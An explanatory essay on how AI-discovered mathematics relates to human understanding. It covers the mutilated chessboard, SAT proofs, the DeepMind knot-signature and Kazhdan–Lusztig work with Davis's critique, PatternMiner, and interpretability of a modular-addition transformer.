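# Machine-found mathematics and human understanding: when AI discoveries can be explained and when they are only verified

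## What is the difference between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why?

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that people suspect is true but have not proved. Once someone proves it, it becomes a theorem. A proof is an argument that starts from accepted assumptions and reaches the statement by steps that allow no exceptions. For most of history, the people who found a proof also more or less understood it, because they had to think it through to write it down. Computers now make it possible for people to have excellent grounds for believing a theorem without having any idea why it is true.

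### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians skip many routine steps in ordinary journal proofs and rely on readers to fill them in. The geometer William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that such proofs are reliable mostly because mathematicians think critically about the ideas, and only secondarily because anyone checks the formal steps.

A formal proof states every logical step in a language with exact rules, and a program called a proof assistant checks the result. The most used proof assistant is Lean. A small component of Lean, the kernel, decides whether each step is valid. The rest of Lean can search for missing steps or fill in routine algebra. It can be large and complicated, but everything it produces has to pass the kernel, so a bug outside the kernel should not let an invalid step through.

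People writing Lean proofs almost always build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems written mostly by hand, rather than starting from bare logic. Someone proving a fact about primes imports Mathlib's definition of a prime number and cites its theorems, much as a journal author cites earlier papers. The kernel has checked those theorems too, so nobody has to take them on trust. The kernel can confirm that a statement follows from the definitions, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If the definition of "prime" were faulty, Lean would accept a valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended. So a person still has to read the definitions and the final statement, though not the proof.

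A result is verified when experts or a computer have checked that it is correct, and understood when people can explain the main idea, rebuild the argument and use it elsewhere. A proof assistant's kernel can check a proof even if nobody understands it in this sense.

### A chessboard and 31 dominoes

The difference appears in a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black posed in 1946. Cutting two diagonally opposite corner squares off an 8 by 8 chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover them exactly?

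Suppose a computer tries every way of placing the dominoes. It scans the board in reading order, stops at the first empty square and puts a domino there. The domino can only extend to the right or downwards, because every earlier square is full or missing, so there are at most two choices. The program picks one and moves on. When it gets stuck, it returns to the last choice and tries the other. With 31 dominoes and at most two choices for each, there are no more than 2³¹ routes to try, about two billion, and many of them fail early. The program finds no tilings of the cut board, whereas the intact board has 12,988,816, according to MathWorld's *Domino Tiling*.

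That is a proof, provided the program is correct, and a proof assistant could check the whole run. But a reader of the output learns only one fact about one board. To find out whether a 10 by 10 board would do any better, or whether moving the missing squares would change the result, the reader would have to run the search again.

Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so cutting both off leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each and therefore cannot cover the remaining board. *Tilings* presents this as a standard example of a colouring argument.

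The same argument covers every larger board with an even side, and every case where the two missing squares share a colour. It also leads naturally to the case where the missing squares have opposite colours. Ralph Gomory proved that the dominoes always fit in that case. His proof uses a closed loop that passes through every square once. Removing one square of each colour cuts the loop into two stretches (one possibly empty), each with an even number of squares, so dominoes laid end to end fill both. With more than two squares missing, equal numbers of each colour no longer guarantee a tiling, and *Tilings* also discusses an impossibility result by Conway that no colouring argument can establish. Someone who understands the chessboard argument can see, at least roughly, where it stops working, which the search does not show.

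Colour is not part of the puzzle's rules, which is why the problem became a famous test for machines. McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, conjectured that it would be very difficult for proof-finding programs. It has proved difficult for SAT solvers, the usual modern tool, which search for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of constraints. For the chessboard, there is one variable for each place a domino could lie, and the constraints require exactly one domino on each square. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (Heule, Kiesl and Biere, 2019) reports that no solver in a 2018 competition finished the 19 by 19 or 20 by 20 board within 5,000 seconds. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that the solver Kissat needed a proof of more than 65 million clauses for the 20 by 20 board, where a clause is roughly one statement that rules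 out some combination of placements.

Bryant and colleagues then added the missing idea by hand. They introduced extra variables that carry the colour imbalance from column to column, keeping only its remainder after division by 3. Proofs of this kind stay below a million clauses for boards up to about 140 by 140. When the proof can also reuse lemmas (intermediate results proved once and applied many times), the limit rises to about 384 by 384, and at that size the proof is shorter than the list of constraints that states the problem. The earlier proof therefore needed 65 million clauses because it lacked a useful concept, not because the theorem required them.

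There is also a proof that doesn't mention colour. In a later introduction to *A tough nut for proof procedures* (1964), McCarthy recounted a small contest to find the least creative proof, one that avoids extraneous ideas like colour. Marvin Minsky's entry starts at a missing corner. The short diagonal beside it has two squares, and the dominoes covering them must each extend into the next diagonal, which has three. That leaves one square, whose domino must extend into the diagonal of four, leaving three squares there, and so on. By the long diagonal of eight, dominoes from this side cover three squares. Dominoes from the other side cover three more, so two squares stay empty. All the squares on any one of these diagonals have the same colour, so this is arguably the colouring argument done one diagonal at a time, but a person could find it without thinking of colour.

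### What mathematicians want from a proof

Thurston thought mathematicians had been misdescribing what they produce. He judged their success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computation, and a controversy followed. Thurston thought people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that few of them doubted the theorem itself. He compared them to a newcomer to computers who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then realises that they didn't really want a list of answers.

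*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's essay without its context. Thurston was defending his work, which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used as an example in a critique of speculative mathematics. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised the essay but complained that it avoided what they saw as the key issues, particularly the reliability of the published record. The two sides were perhaps arguing about different things. Thurston's criterion concerns what a proof is for, and someone can accept it while insisting that the proof be correct first.

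*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) accommodates both concerns. The essay grew out of the mathematician Terence Tao's lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao starts with the crude goal of solving as many problems as possible and revises it each time it proves inadequate, arriving at a five-stage pipeline. Generation produces a proof, verification establishes that it is correct, and exposition makes it possible for a reader to follow. In digestion, other mathematicians absorb the result and build it into their own work. In canonicalization, the last and longest stage, the community restates the result in its natural generality, connects it to related results, finds "its right proof rather than its first proof" and puts it in the textbooks.

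AI has considerably sped up the generation and verification of proofs. Tao expects proofs to pile up before the later stages, which are roughly the work of translation, or turning a machine's result into ideas that people can understand, restate and use. Some proofs already have piled up. A website devoted to Paul Erdős's problems holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of which no expert has yet vouched for. In several cases, the submitter admits to not being qualified to judge the proof.

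Tao's rule of thumb is that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, even if they have a formal proof. The computer scientist Marijn Heule, however, called understanding in mathematics "highly overrated" in an interview in Quanta Magazine, *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025), and said that trust deserves more weight. Both sides can agree that checking a proof is different from understanding it. Whether a checked but unexplained proof counts as mathematical knowledge is a separate dispute.

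### Signs that people have understood a result

Thurston called understanding an individual and internal matter, hard to observe even in oneself. That is awkward for anyone who wants to know whether a machine's result has become human mathematics. There are outward signs, though, and the chessboard has all of them:

- People restate the result without the machine. Anyone who has heard the colouring argument can repeat it on a napkin.
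- Someone finds a shorter proof, as Bryant and colleagues did.
- People extend it. Gomory's theorem deals with the case that the colouring argument leaves open.
- People use the idea elsewhere. Can strips of four squares tile a 10 by 10 board? Two colours give no information here. But sort the squares into four colours, by whether the row number and the column number are odd or even. Each strip covers an even number of squares of every colour, and there are 25 of each, so the answer is no.
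- People teach it. Black's puzzle first appeared in a textbook.

Some of these signs are better evidence of understanding than others. Language models write fluent summaries, so a clear restatement is weaker evidence than it used to be unless its author can also answer questions about it. Extension and reuse are harder to fake. For a new result, the absence of these signs is little evidence either way, because mathematicians take years to absorb a result even when everything goes well.

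Heule, Kiesl and Biere give a small, complete example of turning machine output into a human explanation. Their modified solver produced proofs of the chessboard problem, though not very efficiently. In the output they noticed some unusually short clauses and worked out their role in the proof. Two horizontal dominoes stacked in a 2 by 2 block can be replaced by two vertical ones. So if any tiling exists, there is also one without such a stack, and a proof can ignore every arrangement that contains one. A similar swap removes a horizontal domino lying on top of two vertical ones. With both patterns excluded, far fewer arrangements remain, and they produced proofs for boards up to 50 by 50, each in about a second.

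They describe this argument as completely different from the colouring one and equally short. That seems a little generous, because a solver still has to refute the remaining cases, which take up about half of each proof. The argument explains why the search becomes small better than it explains why the search finds no solution. Still, three people took an idea from a machine's proof, stated it in a paragraph and used it on boards that the solvers in the competition could not handle.

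### Three reasons a result can be opaque

A result is opaque when it has been verified but not understood. The simplest cause is length. *The Science of Brute Force* describes a 200-terabyte computer proof for a problem about colouring whole numbers. A person could check any single step of such a proof, but nobody has time to read every step.

Bad writing can have the same effect. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivialities, hurry past the one new idea and omit the overview that would help a reader decide whether to read on. They can also be too smooth. Human authors tend to slow down, apologise or change notation at the steps they found hard, which helps readers see where to pay attention. Human writing can have these problems too. Thurston wrote up his early theorems on foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) in what he later called a formidable style, which assumed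 a lot of background. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field, and he blamed this partly on how hard the proofs were to learn.

A proof may also depend on concepts that no person has. This is different from the opacity of the machine itself. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, notes that a user cannot directly interpret how a neural network comes to suggest a lemma. People have never had much access to how their colleagues get ideas either, and the lemma itself may be easy to read.

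Philosophers use the word incommensurability for the view that two bodies of thought may have no common set of concepts into which both can be fully translated. The word comes from Greek geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common unit of length. If a machine-found proof is hard to follow only because it is long or badly written, that gives no reason to think it uses concepts people couldn't share. The reader of a long proof may already have every concept in it and lack only the time to work through it. A better writer can fix a badly written proof, as Nat Sothanaphan did by turning a Lean proof of one Erdős problem into a conventional argument.

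In practice the causes are harder to separate than this suggests. Kissat's chessboard proof is long because it doesn't use the notion of colour balance. A proof could likewise look endless to people because they lack a notion that would shorten it. Nobody can be sure that this is the reason until someone finds the notion.

### Shared concepts or alien ones

The opposing view, convergent realism, holds that different capable inquirers tend towards the same concepts because those concepts reflect real structure. On this view, a Martian who thought about dominoes for long enough would arrive at something equivalent to colour balance.

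The two views lead to different expectations about machine-found mathematics. If convergent realism is right, people should be able to understand most opaque results with effort. In working through them, they should find ideas they already have, or new ones they can learn and use in other problems. Machines and people working separately should also often arrive at the same ideas. If incommensurability is right, some results should remain opaque even after experts have had enough time and a decent exposition. The experts could follow every step but still couldn't say what the proof is doing or use its ideas on anything else, while the machine would continue to use those ideas productively.

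The strong form of incommensurability requires concepts that people cannot acquire even with help, so new concepts alone are not evidence for it. When Thurston began to study three-dimensional spaces through hyperbolic geometry, some of the concepts he used every day were foreign to most mathematicians he talked to. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and seminars reported spending three weeks on the details of a single passage. At a workshop in 1980, he found that parts of one proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, while for other parts it was the reverse. The ideas spread slowly, but Thurston was there to answer questions, and he had human spatial intuition. If a concept exists only inside a machine, no one can teach it to the first people who try to learn it unless the machine can.

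Tao observes that AI tools are trained on the output of canonicalization, meaning theories that people have already worked into their best form. A language model that arrives at a familiar concept may therefore have learned it from people, in which case the agreement is weak evidence that independent minds converge. A system trained without human mathematics would be a better test.

One successful translation shows that people can share the ideas behind that particular result, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that they can't, because somebody may succeed later.

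## When a neural network found patterns in knots and symmetric groups, what did mathematicians learn?

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers step by step until the program's outputs match a set of known answers. A trained network can predict very accurately even when its numbers mean nothing to anyone who reads them, so it is a small and fairly manageable case of the problem of translating what a machine has found into something people can understand.

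In 2021, researchers at the AI company DeepMind worked with three mathematicians, András Juhász and Marc Lackenby at Oxford and Geordie Williamson at Sydney, to see whether neural networks could help them find theorems. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) reported a theorem about knots, and a theorem and a conjecture about symmetric groups. The networks helped before anyone knew what to prove, but people stated and proved both theorems, so mathematicians can follow the proofs.

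### From a guess to a conjecture

The method starts with a guess that one quantity depends on others. Davies and colleagues illustrate it with convex polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces and no dents. Someone who didn't know Euler's formula might suspect that a solid's number of faces depends on its other measurements. To test this, they would record the number of faces, number of vertices, number of edges, volume and surface area of many solids. Then they would train a neural network to predict the number of faces from the other four measurements, and test it on solids left out of the training.

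If the network beats chance on the new solids, there is probably a relationship to find. Doing no better than chance is only weak evidence against a relationship, because the pattern may be too complicated for that network to learn.

The next step is to find which inputs matter by measuring saliency, which is how strongly each input affects the output. For the knots, Davies and colleagues calculated how fast the network's error changed as each input changed slightly, ignored the sign, and averaged over all the examples. For the polyhedra, vertices and edges should score high and the other two inputs close to zero. A person who knows to look at only those two numbers will soon notice that the number of faces is the number of edges minus the number of vertices, plus 2.

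A person, not the network, has to state that formula, test it on further examples (including some chosen to break it) and repeat the process if it fails. Saliency can also mislead, because it describes what one network relies on. If two inputs carry the same information, a network may use only one of them, and the other will look irrelevant. A useful check is to train a new network on the salient inputs alone and see whether it does as well as the first.

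This approach works only when people can compute many examples and the pattern shows up in examples small enough to compute. Training takes little computation; each network in the 2021 work took a few hours on a single graphics processor.

### Two ways of measuring a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however the string moves, as long as it isn't cut.

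The signature is an invariant that comes from algebra. To compute it, mathematicians start with a two-sided surface that has the knot as its edge, much as a soap film spans a loop of wire. They draw loops on the surface, push copies of them slightly off it, and record in a table how often each loop winds around each copy. They then make the table symmetric, and the signature is the number of its positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. It is always an even whole number. An unknotted loop has signature 0, and the trefoil, the simplest real knot, has signature 2 or −2 depending on which mirror image it is. Half the signature's absolute value is a lower limit on how many times the string must pass through itself before the knot comes undone.

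Other invariants come from the shape of the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has a hyperbolic (negatively curved) geometry. It can have only one such geometry, so any length or volume measured in it is an invariant of the knot. The hyperbolic volume is the total volume of the space, which is finite (about 2.03 for the figure-eight knot). The injectivity radius indicates how narrow the space gets. It is roughly half the length of the shortest loop that cannot shrink to a point, ignoring the region right next to the knot.

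The signature and the hyperbolic invariants belong to different parts of mathematics, and nobody had connected them. Davies and colleagues guessed that the geometry might predict the signature. They computed about a dozen geometric invariants for some 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and another million random knots drawn with 80 crossings. A network predicted the signature correctly for 78% of the test knots, compared with 25% by chance. Its wrong predictions were all off by 2, the smallest possible error.

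The three inputs with high saliency all describe the cusp, the region immediately around the knot. A cross-section of the cusp is a flat torus, like the screen of an old video game where anything that leaves by one edge returns at the opposite one. One loop on the torus, the meridian, goes once around the string, and another, the longitude, runs along it. Unrolling the torus onto a plane turns each loop into a displacement, which a complex number can represent. The three inputs were the longitude's displacement, λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridian's displacement, μ. A new network given only these three numbers did as well as the original.

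The mathematicians then combined them into the real part of λ/μ, which they named the natural slope. To picture it, suppose someone leaves the meridian at right angles and walks straight until they meet it again. Their route amounts to the longitude minus some multiple of the meridian, and that multiple is the natural slope. It need not be a whole number, because the walker may return to a different point on the meridian from where they started.

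A straight-line fit using the slope alone also reached 78%. The signature is roughly half the slope, and the first network gained nothing from the other measurements.

### Why the first conjecture failed

A relationship that holds roughly in data needs an exact statement before anyone can prove it. The first attempt allowed a gap that grows with the volume:

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

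Here c₁ and c₂ are constants that work for every hyperbolic knot. Several large datasets supported the conjecture. The researchers then generated about 36,000 knots by closing up braids of a special form, chosen to break the conjecture, and some of these knots were counterexamples.

Repeatedly adding full twists to three strands of a knot that run side by side in the same direction can make the conjecture fail. On average, each twist changes twice the signature by 8 and the slope by 9, so after a hundred twists the gap between them has grown by about a hundred. But by a theorem of Thurston's, the volume usually stays below a fixed ceiling no matter how many twists are added, so no choice of constants can make the conjecture true. Randomly drawn knots rarely contain long runs of identical twists, which is probably why the failure did not show up in the first datasets.

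The injectivity radius does register the twisting. A loop that encircles the three strands gets shorter and shorter as the twists accumulate, so the radius shrinks. The theorem that the mathematicians eventually proved is that, for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot,

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

The data show that c must be at least 0.23392, and Davies and colleagues think it reasonable to conjecture that 0.3 is enough. They also found that the injectivity radius is rarely very small, even for knots of large volume, so the bound is usually useful.

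*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), by Juhász, Lackenby and two of the DeepMind researchers, gives the full proof, and its main idea explains most of the formula. Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland had already shown how to find the signature from any surface with the knot as its edge, even a one-sided surface like a Möbius strip. The signature equals half the slope at which the edge winds around the knot, give or take an amount no larger than the surface's complexity (roughly, the number of independent loops on it). The proof builds a surface whose edge has nearly the natural slope and whose complexity is limited by the volume, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2 and the volume. The volume divided by the radius cubed can be read as roughly the number of small pieces needed to fill the space, since a small ball of radius r has a volume of about r³ (times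 a constant). More pieces leave room for a more complicated surface.

A second version of the theorem doesn't use the injectivity radius and instead treats the short loops individually. The proof singles out the loops that link the knot an odd number of times. This fits the twisting example, because twisting two or four strands instead of three changes the slope and twice the signature at the same rate, so no gap develops between them.

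The theorem also suggests why the network's accuracy was only 78%. It confines twice the signature to a band around the slope. Signatures are even, so twice the signature is a multiple of four, and a band more than a few units wide can contain several such multiples, so the salient numbers may not determine the signature.

Topologists can use the relationship between the signature and the natural slope in both directions. They already used the signature to study four-dimensional questions, such as how simple a surface can be if it lies in half of four-dimensional space and has the knot as its boundary. The natural slope now gives them information about these questions too. In the other direction, the signature gives information about Dehn surgery, which means cutting out a tube around the knot and gluing it back differently. Most such surgeries produce another hyperbolic space, and the signature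 limits which ones can produce a space that isn't hyperbolic.

### Polynomials from a graph without names

The second case concerns the symmetric group S_N, which consists of all permutations, or rearrangements, of N objects. A string such as 1324 represents a permutation. Swapping two entries so that the larger comes first counts as a step up. The Bruhat interval between two permutations contains every permutation on an upward path from the first to the second, with an arrow for each upward swap.

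The interval from 1234 to 2341, for instance, has eight permutations, connected like the corners of a cube. The interval from 1324 to 3412 has ten, with four just above the bottom one and four just below the top one.

Every such pair of permutations has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. For the cube it is 1, and for the interval with ten permutations it is 1 + q. These polynomials matter in representation theory, the study of how symmetries can act on spaces, because in several important cases they govern the structure of the basic actions that make up all others. A complicated recursion defines the polynomials, and it is still unclear how their properties follow from it, according to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*. Mathematicians conjectured in 1979 that the coefficients are never negative, and Ben Elias and Williamson proved this in general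 in 2014.

The recursion uses the permutations themselves. In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the graph's dots and arrows determine the polynomial even with the names removed. If this combinatorial invariance conjecture is true, someone given the second picture should be able to get 1 + q without knowing where the picture came from. (The full conjecture covers all Coxeter groups, a larger family of groups generated by reflections.) One obstacle was that the interesting graphs are enormous. The largest in S₉ has 362,880 dots, too many for people to develop much feeling for the picture.

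Davies and colleagues trained a graph network to predict each coefficient of the polynomial from the nameless graph. In a graph network, every dot repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. They used about 24,000 different graphs, and accuracy ranged from 63% to 98% depending on the coefficient. They then tried other ways of presenting the interval. Accuracy rose to between 95.6% and 99% with a smaller graph inspired by earlier mathematical work, which suggested that this graph contained most of the relevant information.

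The researchers kept roughly the top 1% of dots in each graph, ranked by saliency, and looked at the arrows between them with the labels restored. Each arrow stands for a swap. Swaps that involve the smallest or largest entry, which they call extremal reflections, appeared more often than expected, and swaps of neighbouring values appeared less often. The pattern persisted when they retrained the network ten times. It was surprising, partly because the network's input did not include the labels, and they could not be worked out from the graph.

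The cube hints at why extremal swaps matter. Four of its eight permutations begin with 1, and they form a square, which is an interval in the smaller group S₃ with a 1 added in front. The four arrows leading out of that square all move the 1. Williamson and his colleagues found that, in general, an interval in S_N splits similarly into a part that looks like an interval in S_{N−1} and a part made from hypercubes (squares, cubes and their higher-dimensional relatives), formed by one set of extremal arrows. They called this a hypercube decomposition.

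Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2021), in *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, proved a formula that computes the polynomial from these two parts. But picking out the smaller interval requires the names of the permutations, and the conjecture is that the polynomial can be determined without them, so the formula does not settle the conjecture.

A graph without names may contain many pieces with the right shape to serve as the smaller interval. Blundell and colleagues conjectured that the formula gives the same answer whichever piece you choose. If so, nobody needs the names, and the invariance conjecture for symmetric groups follows. A computer confirmed their conjecture for all of the roughly three million intervals in groups up to S₇, and for a sample of more than 130,000 from S₈ and S₉. That is a lot of evidence, but the evidence from knots had also looked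 convincing until someone searched for counterexamples.

### Where the conjecture stands in 2026

Mathematicians soon extended and reused the hypercube decomposition, which are among the better signs that people have understood an idea. Barkley and Gaetz (2023), in *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals*, modified it and proved invariance for a restricted class of intervals. Barkley and Gaetz (2024), in *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals*, then proved the hypercube conjecture for intervals that start from the unpermuted order. *A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials* (2024) built on the decomposition by introducing amazing hypercube decompositions and double shortcuts. It used them to state a conjecture about graphs that doesn't mention the polynomials but would imply invariance for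 symmetric groups.

In May 2026 the full conjecture was still open, and *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) described the hypercube approach as "very promising". Other mathematicians had taken a different approach, studying paths through the interval, and proved invariance for the lower-order terms of a related family of polynomials. In January, Grant Barkley, Christian Gaetz and Thomas Lam had proved invariance for the coefficient of q for every Coxeter group in *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2026).

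In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an unreleased model, including a proof of the combinatorial invariance conjecture. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The proofs are at different stages of verification, and only some have been formalised in Lean (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) calls the combinatorial invariance proof the resolution of the conjecture, whereas *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (Caselli and Marietti, 2026) calls it a claimed proof and leaves its eventual status open.

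Mathematicians are still working on the problem. Caselli and Marietti had nearly finished an algorithm that computes the polynomials from the unlabeled graph for some families of intervals. The conjecture was their main motivation, but they published anyway because they consider the approach interesting in its own right. They have a point, since a proof that the graph determines the polynomial need not provide a convenient way to compute it. Invariance alone also would not imply the stronger statement that every hypercube decomposition gives the right answer.

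*Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026) proves a case of another stronger conjecture, which remains unsettled in general. The conjecture breaks intervals into flipclasses, which are families of paths that small local changes turn into one another. Two AI models helped by suggesting one of the paper's theorems and its proof. So mathematicians are still looking for a good explanation of invariance, even though a proof of it is already in circulation.

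### How much did the networks contribute?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis responded to the 2021 work within about a week, in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021). He accepted the account of how the researchers had used the networks and did not dispute the theorems' mathematical value. He objected that Davies and colleagues had overstated the role of machine learning, and that the popular press had overstated it wildly.

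Davis divides the knot project into eleven steps and finds that only two used machine learning: testing whether the geometry predicts the signature, and narrowing the inputs to three. The mathematicians chose the invariants, invented the slope, suspected that there were counterexamples and proved the theorem. Specialised non-AI software generated the data. Because the problem had a dozen inputs, nearly three million examples and a relationship that turned out to be simple, Davis sees little reason to use a network with 200,000 adjustable numbers and thinks ordinary statistics would probably have worked.

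The evidence mostly supports this. A straight-line fit using the slope did as well as the network, so the network had not found anything subtler. A straight-line fit using the original inputs might have missed the pattern, because calculating the slope involves dividing by one of them, but statisticians have many other ways to fit a curve to three variables.

Davis's count seems incomplete, though, because the saliency scores may have helped again at the tenth step, where Davis gives them no credit. When the first conjecture failed, the mathematicians repaired it with the injectivity radius, which Davies and colleagues describe as one of the next most salient inputs. The short loops used in the second version of the theorem were also among the salient features. Topologists might well have thought of both anyway, given what twisting does to a knot.

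A simple method could have found this pattern, but as far as anyone knows, nobody had compared the signature with the shape of the cusp, even though people could already compute both for millions of knots. The network made it easy to test a vague hunch about a dozen quantities at once.

Davis concedes much more for the symmetric groups, where the inputs were huge graphs, the relationship was complicated, and the mathematicians had not expected the overrepresented arrows. Davis still points out that expert knowledge went into almost every stage, including the design of the network, which followed known ways of computing the polynomials. Davis also asks how many ways of presenting the interval the researchers tried before one worked. Without that number, it is hard to tell how much searching the network saved them.

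Davis's remaining complaint is about the phrase "guiding human intuition". For Davis, grasping a mathematical idea intuitively means connecting it to something familiar, so that it makes sense without explicit calculation. No teacher tries to give students that kind of grasp by telling them that a pattern holds in a certain percentage of millions of examples, mostly because of features A, B and C. This seems right about saliency scores, which suggest where to look. The understanding came later, when people worked out that the slope measures a walk across a torus or that fixing one entry leaves a smaller permutation. Davies and colleagues also call their method a "test bed for intuition", which describes it better and which Davis might have accepted.

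### Who supplied the concepts?

In the knot case, people supplied all the concepts. Every input was a quantity that mathematicians had already defined, and the network showed that three inputs were enough. The natural slope was new, but a person built it from familiar quantities and gave it a geometric meaning. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether machines form concepts that people lack.

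The result on symmetric groups is harder to judge. The network was given only the dots, the arrows and the number of arrows at each dot, yet the regions it relied on contained an excess of swaps of a kind that mathematicians could name. A program trained on no mathematical writing was, in effect, using structure that human labels could describe, as we would expect if convergent realism were true. But this is weak evidence, because human algorithms shaped the network's design and the more accurate version used a graph inspired by human work. The hypercube decomposition also appeared only when people asked why those swaps were there. Saliency ranks inputs but does not reveal what a network computes from them, so other researchers have tried to read the computation directly.

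A language model can now do much of the human work in this loop. In PatternMiner, by Zeng and colleagues, a language model chooses the question, generates the data, trains a small network or simpler statistical model, inspects it, states a conjecture, searches for counterexamples and attempts a proof. They tried it on five well-known problems in algebraic combinatorics and got new results on four. On Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, PatternMiner rediscovered that invariance holds for intervals up to length 12. It also proved restrictions on how invariance could fail at length 13, but OpenAI's later proof made those restrictions redundant.

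Some of its other findings were already in the literature. Using a set of decision trees, a much simpler tool than a neural network, it rediscovered a classical condition on Kronecker coefficients (numbers that describe how representations combine), which tends to support Davis's point about ordinary statistics. The system's interpretations could also be uninformative. In one test, features that a popular interpretability method extracted from a network scored 0.9854 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while random combinations of the same internal numbers scored 0.9855.

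Its most striking result still needed human guidance. The problem was to tell when certain counts of nested lines, planes and higher-dimensional spaces are zero. A simplified test checks only some of the dimensions, and the language model kept searching for zeros that such a test could detect only by using five dimensions, then six, then seven. Zeng and colleagues told it to look for a construction that would work at every size. It found one, along with a proof that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for the test.

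## Can the mathematics inside a trained network be read out directly?

Microscope AI is a proposal to train a model to predict something and then, instead of letting it act in the world, study its insides to find out what it has learned. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), his interpretation of the views of Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Olah compares it with Google Translate, which gives its users translations, while a microscope would let people learn what the program has learned about language.

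Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI systems that act. But he thought that people could in principle turn a network into code they can follow, even if the code were as long as the core of an operating system. This appeals to mathematicians because a network that predicts well may depend on a pattern that nobody has stated. It is hard to know whether anyone has read such a pattern correctly, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers networks, have practised on small networks trained on mathematics, where they already know the right answers.

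### Adding remainders with waves

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as a clock does with 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and presented the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing showed that 5 comes after 4. At first the network only memorised those pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, so it had evidently learned a general method.

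The method puts the numbers around a circle. Modulo 7, for example, the numbers sit about 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The two angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. This is the correct answer, since 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself. To add two angles, it uses an identity from school trigonometry (and a similar one for sines):

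cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

In the example this gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 2, gets the maximum score of 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, still score 0.62. With 113 numbers on the circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish reliably.

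The remedy is to use several waves at once. In a second wave, each number moves two positions around the circle instead of one, so the near misses fall in different places:

| Possible answer | First wave | Second wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
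| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Only the right answer scores high on both waves. The network that added modulo 113 used five waves, which moved 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions per step.

Nanda and colleagues had several reasons to believe this account. When they broke the network's input layer down into its 56 possible frequencies, only six had any strength, and the later layers used five of those. A formula containing just the five waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Deleting any one of the five from the outputs made the network's errors much worse, while deleting everything except the five reduced its loss (the measure of error used in training) by 70%. The five waves alone therefore performed better than the full network, presumably because the rest was useless residue from training.

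Knowing the network's method also let the researchers watch it form. The waves grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. The method had been developing for most of that time, although the improvement looked sudden from outside.

The mathematics was already known. Andrey Gromov showed in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) that a person can write down the weights of a simple network that solves the problem with the same kind of interfering waves. So modular addition shows that researchers can read a network's solution when it uses textbook mathematics.

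### One network, two descriptions

Modular addition is a special case of multiplication in a group, which is a collection of operations where doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. The symmetric group S₅, for example, has 120 permutations, so its multiplication table has 14,400 entries.

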